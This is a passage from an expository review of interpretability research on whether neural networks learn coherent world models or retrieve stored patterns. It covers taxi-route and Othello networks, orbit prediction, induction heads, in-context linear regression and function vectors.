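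In all three cases, nearly every predicted next move was legal. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The table shows how the networks did on the other tests, including one in which the researchers replaced some of a network's moves with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
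|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. They placed the intersections correctly and added a false street only when no real one fitted the route. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. The researchers also reconstructed a map from true routes with random errors inserted at the same rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

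The two Othello networks described earlier also differed on these measures. The one trained on random games, whose internal board researchers had decoded and edited, did well on both and kept making legal moves after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21: when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. A model can therefore get the final answer right without consistently tracking which arrangements remain possible.

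### The map inside the taxi network

The reconstructed map came from the network's outputs, so its errors could arise because the network's internal map was wrong or because the network lost track of its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network and found that the errors came mostly from losing track of position.

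They averaged the activations at each intersection to get a direction for it, and could then identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes. To test whether the network used these directions, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct move from the new location. It did so in 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection, and never without an edit.

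The network also represented the streets between intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection into the network and gave it a move, the direction representing the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a small part of its residual stream. These directions overlap, so activity along one partly activates others. The signal for the true intersection is normally strong enough to dominate, but it weakens late in a ride when the destination is still far away. The signal for a wrong intersection can then exceed it, and the network makes a move that would be legal at that wrong intersection. Positions late in a ride and far from the destination make up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the map test.

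This also changes how to interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. The model's activations encoded the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures came mostly from the model losing track of its position during the continuation rather than from treating the two starting positions as different places.

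Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout the ride raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under the most disruptive detours from 63% to 72%. These gains closed only about a third of the gap in compression and a quarter of the gap in detour success, so weak position signals may not fully explain either gap.

The original verdict is better supported for the other two networks. In these, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 to 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, a stricter standard than the averages in the table. Edits to the position worked reliably for a similarly small share of intersections. The same kind of network can therefore learn a good map or a poor one, depending largely on the routes in its training data.

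Training methods also affect coherence. A transformer can look back at the whole history at every step, so ordinary training doesn't force it to summarize that history in one consistent state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next move. They also made six passes through the random walks instead of one. The longer training alone gave a compression score of 0.65 and valid routes in 85% of cases with 75% detours. Adding the next-state objective raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%, and the reconstructed map had fewer false streets, though still some.

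Training a model to predict further ahead can also introduce errors. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a minimal linear model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which neither route contained, because C and D both lead to E. They reduced such illegal shortcuts in larger networks by tying each prediction to the internal state the network later reached.

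### Learning a new task from a few examples

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe to test how a network generalizes from a small amount of new data. For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so two openings that led to the same board always had the same label. They fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, recorded its predictions for other openings, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

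If the network generalizes from the board, openings that lead to the same board should get the same prediction in each run, and openings that lead to different boards should often get different predictions. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second, where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84.

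Another experiment in the study suggests that the games had taught the network something about boards that it could use on a new task. The researchers fine-tuned networks to report whether black or white had more discs. The transformer that had learned the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The result with random labels, taken at face value, suggests that the games had taught it nothing it could reuse. But random labels may be a strange task, because they require the network to treat nearly identical boards as unrelated.

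Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a failure may come from the new training rather than from what the network had already learned. The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 fine-tuning examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for telling boards apart rose to 0.85, while its score for treating the same board alike fell to 0.58.

The study's clearest finding about Othello is that the networks were worse at telling boards apart when the boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on these boards and 0.63 on boards with different legal next moves. All five types of network tested showed this pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, even the wrong boards they produced often had the right legal moves.

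Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to predict what can come next. That could be all their training requires, but it would be a poor basis for other tasks. But the taxi network shows that a network can group states by their legal moves and still represent them separately. For 91% of intersections, the internal direction was closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves, yet Beckmann and colleagues could still tell almost all of them apart. They argue that the grouping helps, because a network that confuses two such intersections still makes a legal move.

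### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits in ten million solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton's law, this is

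$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind them. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as one in which force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

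A comparison method used the true masses, positions and velocities, and made its predictions from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

A network can predict an orbit without using Newton's law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A planet's orbit also depends very little on the planet's mass, so the orbit alone doesn't reveal that mass, which is part of Newton's formula. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two force values for each test system, and they got much the same result with two bodies of similar mass.

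They also gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a list of positions with a few force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so failing this kind of test doesn't show that a model lacks the law. The model may only have failed to recognize that the law applied.

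In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the token vectors explained 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate the force, which depends on distance.

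Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks more robust. The networks' representations depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Positions available | Probe score for force | Probe score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network seemed to compute the force and use it to predict the next position, as in Newton's theory. Given 100, it seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as in Kepler's, and its predictions were more accurate. This evidence comes only from probes, and all the planets orbited the same sun, so the networks never had to handle different masses. Still, a network that fails a test for Newton's theory may have a compact and correct model of orbits.

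### The same picture from different networks

Some kinds of disorder don't affect a network's outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and calculates its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second to copy the picture using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

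The pictures are practically identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the final output, and changing any weight distorts the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured, because it splits one idea into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

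Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. They point out that this could mean either that GPT-4 had developed one general procedure or that its separate procedures now covered more cases.

The skull network is limited evidence about language models, because a network that draws only one picture gains little from representing symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified network. Llama 3 models use some of the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, words and code, which is some direct evidence against fracture in arithmetic.

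### What incoherence says about retrieval

A network can pass these coherence tests by looking things up and can fail them while computing, so the tests don't show whether it retrieves. No rule would let a network derive Manhattan's streets, so any network that navigates the city has to memorize them. A table showing where each move leads from each intersection would score perfectly on both of the taxi study's measures. The predictions that yielded Newton's law also came from a form of lookup, nearest-neighbour matching. It worked because the researchers had supplied the right description of each state.

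Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls the second possibility fractured understanding. Such a network has learned real regularities and predicts from them, but it relies on many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. Freeborn distinguishes this from memorizing the training data, which captures no regularities. The local rules in OthelloGPT and the heuristics for arithmetic fit the description of fractured understanding well.

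The taxi networks trained on shortest routes come closest to what the retrieval view predicts. They do very well on ordinary trips but fail after a few unexpected turns, as they might if they were piecing together familiar stretches of road. But Beckmann and colleagues found that even these networks internally represent the direction of the destination. When the researchers rotated this representation, the taxi typically headed within about 26 degrees of the new direction.

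The random-walk network also does worse in situations that were rare in training, as nearest-neighbour matching would predict, and that explanation would be hard to rule out from its outputs alone. But when the network made illegal moves, the correct position was usually still present inside it, and strengthening that position corrected many of those moves. A network that only matched the route to similar ones in its training data would have no such position to strengthen.

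## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

The taxi and board game networks each learned one world from very many examples. A language model can also pick up a pattern that appears only in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After a few labelled examples, it can often label the next one correctly, even though its weights don't change. If the pattern is new, the model can't have stored it in training, so people who hold the retrieval view have to explain what the model retrieves.

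### Copying what came next

The induction head is the best-understood mechanism for in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a prompt is "morv telk suzz prin morv", where each invented word is one token. If the pattern repeats, the next word should be "telk".

Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. The first head records at each position which token came before. The second, the induction head, compares the current token, "morv", with these records. It finds a match at "telk", attends to that position and raises the score of "telk" as the next token.

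| Position | Token | Record added by the first head | Matches "morv"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | morv | none | no |
| 2 | telk | morv | yes |
| 3 | suzz | telk | no |
| 4 | prin | suzz | no |
| 5 | morv | prin | no |

The word "telk" comes from the prompt. If the prompt had begun "morv prin", the same two heads would have promoted "prin". Training can only have supplied the rule, which works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized word pairs don't help.

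The rule also causes predictable mistakes. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once induction heads had formed, models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted another "Dursley".

### How much in-context learning depends on these heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 is like giving the right token one and a half times the probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with a single layer, where one head cannot use another's output, never developed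 induction heads or much in-context learning.

Something else could have caused both changes, so the researchers altered the architecture to let a single head match on the preceding token. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

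"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes weaker claims about larger models. It calls its ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models with MLP layers. It reports no ablations for its largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and describes the evidence for them as mainly correlational. Other mechanisms that need two heads to work together may have formed at the same time as induction heads.

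Later ablations support a narrower claim. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that removing induction heads impaired a model's recall of a list in order more than removing random heads did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in the small open models it tested, removing the strongest induction head reduced in-context copying, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, matter more than induction heads for learning from a few examples.

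### Copying meanings instead of tokens

Literal copying cannot explain translation, because the right word may not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads in their largest model also matched text by meaning. In one test, each line of the prompt contained a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number that labelled the combination. For "January bird", one head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, the head gave about 65% of its attention to lines of the right category.

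In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that separate heads are responsible for much of this. A model may split a rare word such as "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head promotes "w" first and "ax" only afterwards. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads whose activations just before the word was repeated already made "ax" more likely as its second token. These heads, which the researchers call concept induction heads, attended to the end of the earlier "waxwing", where the model has gathered the meaning of the whole word.

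They tested both kinds of head with lists of ten words, which the model had to copy, translate or otherwise convert in order. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |

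The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote different code that does the same thing. The models kept the meaning but lost the exact wording, which is hard to explain if copying only matches strings of tokens. However, concept heads depend on training more than token heads do. To translate a French word in the prompt, for example, the model must already know its English equivalent.

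### Induction over roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a more abstract form of induction in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two complete triples of random tokens and a third triple without its last token. All three followed the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. After "morv telk morv" and "suzz prin suzz", for example, "dorp laff" should continue with "dorp". The model got 95% of these problems right.

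Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that together solve the task. Heads in early layers compare the tokens within each triple and mark the last one by its role, as a repeat of either the first or the second token. Heads in middle layers use the roles in the two complete triples to predict the role of the missing token. Later heads fetch the token that has this role in the third triple.

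The main intervention tested whether the middle heads carried the answer token itself or its role in the pattern. It used two prompts with the same answer, "dorp". One was an ABA prompt ending in "dorp laff", and the other was an ABB prompt ending in "laff dorp". Moving the heads' activations from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt pushed the model towards "laff", the second token of the ABA triple. If the activations had carried the answer itself, the transfer should have changed nothing. They therefore encoded the rule "repeat the second token", whichever token that was.

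Removing the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to remove almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The middle heads are also largely distinct from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two sets of scores.

The experiment shows that the model infers from the prompt which pattern applies, then fills it with tokens it has never seen together. Yang and colleagues consider these results "strikingly at odds" with descriptions of language models as approximate retrieval engines. That conclusion is too strong, mainly because ABA is itself a pattern with gaps, which a model could learn from the repetition in ordinary text. Chollet could call it a template. The activations also kept some information about the particular tokens, so the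 roles were not perfectly abstract.

### Fitting a line in the forward pass

In a harder test, researchers train transformers on prompts whose answers appear in neither the prompt nor the training data. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a version in which each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a hidden linear function and ends with a new input. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to work it out from the examples.

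*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a 16-layer transformer trained this way with textbook methods. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them. The transformer's predictions were almost identical to those of least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. A form of nearest-neighbour matching, which averages the outputs of the three most similar inputs, was a much poorer match. When the examples were noisy, the best match was ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards smaller weights. The strength of the pull matched what probability theory recommends for each level of noise.

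Probes could also recover the weights of the hidden function from the activations, most accurately around the twelfth layer. An intermediate quantity used in both gradient descent and ridge regression became readable earlier, around the seventh layer. The probes did worse on a control network that always saw the same function. But Akyürek and colleagues did not edit these quantities to test whether the network used them.

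von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific mechanism. Gradient descent improves a fit in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They proved that a single attention layer can carry out one such step if it omits softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into proportions.

Suppose the hidden function is $y = 3x$ and the prompt gives two examples, (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the input 4. Gradient descent starts with a slope of $w = 0$. With $N$ examples and a step size of $\eta$, one step changes the slope by

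$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, this is 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2), or 1.5. The prediction for 4 is therefore 1.5 × 4 = 6, halfway to the right answer of 12. The same prediction can be written as

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \times x_{\text{new}}),$$

which is what an attention head without softmax computes. It compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying them, which gives 4 and 8. It uses these scores to weight the outputs 3 and 6, and adds the results to get 12 + 48 = 60. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 6. A second layer could take another step, which would raise the slope to 2.25 and the prediction to 9.

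When von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer network of this type, its weights matched their construction after a simple rescaling. Its errors grew like those of gradient descent when the inputs went beyond the training range. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched an improved version of it. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network seemed to copy each output next to its input, much as the first head in an induction circuit copies the preceding token.

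Researchers disagree about which method deeper networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a faster method that also takes the curvature of the error into account. Either way, the network calculates a new function from the examples, so the disagreement matters little to whether language models retrieve templates.

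The more serious objection is that language models may not do anything like this. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the regression networks trained only on regression prompts, while language models train on ordinary text. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues would require some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and those in LLaMA-7B are much less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, but LLaMA-7B's predictions on a news classification task changed when the researchers reordered them.

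These are good reasons to reject the general claim that in-context learning is gradient descent. They don't show that language models retrieve templates, since many other ways of learning from examples depend on the order of the examples.

### Choosing a stored task or solving a new one

A network trained on regression problems could still solve new ones by retrieval, memorizing the functions from training and choosing the one that best fits each prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. They trained transformers on a fixed number of functions, with fresh examples each time, and then tested them on new functions.

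They could calculate exactly what the best possible retriever would predict. It averages the stored weights $w_i$, giving each a share $p_i$ that depends on how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat w = \sum_i p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The alternative was ridge regression, which is the best method when the function could be anything.

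The two methods can make very different predictions. Suppose a network has stored only the slopes 1 and 4, and the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). These lie on a line through the origin with slope 2, so the correct output for the input 3 is 6. The squared errors add up to 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, so the retriever assigns nearly all the probability to slope 1 and predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and predicts 5.7.

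With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the retriever, doing very well on the functions it had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more training functions, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the retriever on new functions.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more examples of each function. With up to about 16,000 training functions, this made the network more like the retriever. With about 33,000 or more, it made the network more like ridge regression, even on the functions it had trained on. More training should have favoured retrieval, because the best retriever makes the fewest errors on those functions. Training a smaller network four times as long did not change the number of functions at which the switch occurred.

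They also tested functions halfway between two training functions. With 32 training functions, the network did as badly on these as the retriever, but with about 33,000 it did as well as ridge regression.

The researchers also tested whether the network might be retrieving from blurred memories. They compared it with a retriever that spread each stored function over a range of similar ones, using the amount of blur that worked best on new functions. The transformer still did better. This result is directly relevant to approximate retrieval, which resembles a blurred memory more than an exact lookup.

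Coverage of the possible functions doesn't explain the result either. When the inputs grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the number of training functions needed for the switch only roughly doubled each time. The space of possible functions grows exponentially with input length, so the training functions covered a shrinking part of it. At about a million training functions, the network stayed close to ridge regression at all three sizes, while the retriever fell further behind as the inputs grew.

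The number of functions at which the switch happened also depended on the network. Weight decay lowered that number, much as it had favoured the algorithm in modular addition, and giving a small network more capacity raised it.

### When each strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled the competition between retrieval and a general method in three settings: linear regression, classification and an urn task. In the urn task, the network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to estimate the share of each colour. It could either identify an urn from training or count the colours in the prompt.

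Their model weighs how well each strategy predicts the training data against how complex it is:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{retrieval})}{P(\text{general method})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is retrieval's advantage in predicting the training data, and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and a third that sets the size of the penalty, come from fitting the model to trained networks. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. A list of stored tasks gets longer with every task, while the instructions for counting colours stay the same length.

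With only these three fitted constants, the model closely predicted the outputs of trained transformers. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. According to the model, networks first learn the general method because it is simpler. If there are few enough tasks, they later switch to retrieval because it makes fewer errors on the training data. The time before this switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

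This is the reverse of what happened in modular addition, where the network memorized first. The general algorithm for modular addition answered every training question correctly, so memorizing had no lasting advantage. But in these settings, a network that has memorized the training tasks can predict them better than one that hasn't.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. They found that even with many tasks, further training slowly moved the network towards retrieval. If so, the general method may be a long phase rather than a final state. Under their model, though, it can last indefinitely when the two strategies make nearly the same predictions. Wider networks tended more towards retrieval because their complexity penalty was smaller.

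These results are hard to apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues note that no one knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks or count them. The training text is extremely varied, which favours general methods, but the models are very large, which favours retrieval. A language model may well do both, retrieving for common tasks and using a general method for others.

### Is induction a kind of retrieval?

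An induction head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies the token that followed it, which is a lookup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism as conditional retrieval of tokens from the context, and Olsson and colleagues compare it to a nearest-neighbour algorithm. A supporter of the retrieval view could therefore argue that induction heads only add a second database, the prompt, to the one in the weights.

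D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) make this reading precise in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They trained small transformers on random sequences in which each token depended on the few before it. The induction circuits compared the latest tokens with every earlier stretch of the sequence and gave closer matches exponentially more weight. If each matching token multiplies the weight by 5, a stretch with two matching tokens gets 25 times the weight of one with none. Older n-gram models combined evidence from long and short phrases in a similar way.

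Kambhampati's comparison of language models to n-gram models is thus quite accurate for these circuits, except that an induction head takes its counts from the prompt instead of the training text. Kambhampati and Chollet claim that models depend on patterns stored in training, but induction heads work equally well on random tokens, so they don't depend on stored content.

Fetching a value is also part of almost any computation. Computer programs read variables from memory, and Yang and colleagues compare the last stage of their circuit to this operation. A program has to work out which variable to read, so it isn't retrieving its answer. In the ABA task, the first two groups of heads determine which variable to read.

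Still, an ordinary induction head can only repeat what the prompt contains, so it could not supply the result of 1265 − 118. Induction heads are evidence against verbatim recall and against matching the prompt to similar training examples, but they fit slot-filling well, since the prompt provides what goes in the slots. The regression networks are better evidence against slot-filling because they calculate answers they were never given. They also derive a new linear function for each prompt, using a method they learned in training. But they are trained only on that kind of problem, and given the objections of Shen and colleagues, it is still unclear whether a language model does anything similar with the examples in its prompt.

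## Function vectors and task vectors: stored procedures that can be moved between prompts

After the examples "hot → cold" and "up → down", a language model will usually continue "dark →" with "light". In 2023, two groups found that much of what the model takes from such examples is stored in a single vector. If researchers copy this vector into a prompt that has no examples, the model will often do the same task.

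### Moving a task to another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model several examples followed by a dummy word and a final arrow. They saved the activations at that arrow in a middle layer and called them a task vector. They then ran the model on a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and overwrote the arrow's activations with the saved ones. The vector cannot contain the answer for the new word, because the first prompt had the dummy word in its place.

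LLaMA-13B gave the right antonym 19% of the time without examples, 74% with the vector and 80% with the examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense and the researchers inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

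Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts with ten examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads out of 448 with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' averages,

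$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on that task. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten good examples.

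| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means" with an antonym of *x* 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. With the English–French vector, it gave "tous les jours" as the meaning of "daily".

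### What the later layers do with it

Todd and colleagues point out that the vector can't produce antonyms by shifting every word's representation by a fixed amount, which would be the simplest explanation. If adding $v$ turns "big" into "small", adding $v$ again has to turn "small" back into "big". The two shifts add up to $2v$, so $2v$ must be zero, which means $v$ is also zero and changes nothing.

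The vector might instead make a set of likely answers more probable. The one for capitals does favour words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words to the same degree. For antonyms, accuracy was 48.2% with the real vector and 4.8% with the substitute. Substitutes matched to the real vector across the whole vocabulary reached 39.6% for antonyms, but only 29.0% for capitals, compared with 83.2% for the real vector.

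Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect in the last ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" in later layers rather than performing the task itself.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this more directly, using the ABA and ABB patterns of random tokens from the previous section. Without examples, Gemma 2 2B correctly completed 1% of the ABA patterns and 11% of the ABB patterns. Function vectors raised these figures to 86% and 89%. When the researchers also switched off nine heads that fetch the answer token, accuracy dropped to 13% and 29%. The model therefore still needed those heads to apply the rule that the vector supplied.

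A patch in a late layer is harder to interpret. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 34 factual relations in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 66.0% when the examples in the prompt were intact and 40.0% when they were disrupted. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions from the intact run into the disrupted run raised accuracy to 60.5%, while copying all the others changed nothing. But the copying was done at layer 30 of 32, where function vectors no longer have much effect, and both runs asked about the same item, so the 73 dimensions may well have carried the answer instead of the relation.

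### Adding vectors together

Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors for tasks by arithmetic. Given a list of countries, one task was to copy the first, another was to copy the last, and a third was to give the capital of the first. They combined these to get a vector for the capital of the last country:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

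They did the same for other operations on the last item of a list. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Vector from examples | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

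For capitals, the combined vector did almost twice as well as prompting with ten examples, but it hardly worked for antonyms and translation. Todd and colleagues suggest the method depends on the model having separate mechanisms for choosing a word from the list and transforming it.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. However, heads that scored high as one kind tended to score fairly high as the other, so earlier researchers who removed induction heads had probably removed some function-vector heads too.

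Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap grew with model size.

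This is consistent with Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model's predictions improve later in a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more on that measure in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* helps explain why the two measures differ. Beyond the first few tokens of a text, removing function-vector heads initially did more harm, but the harm from removing induction heads kept growing as the text went on.

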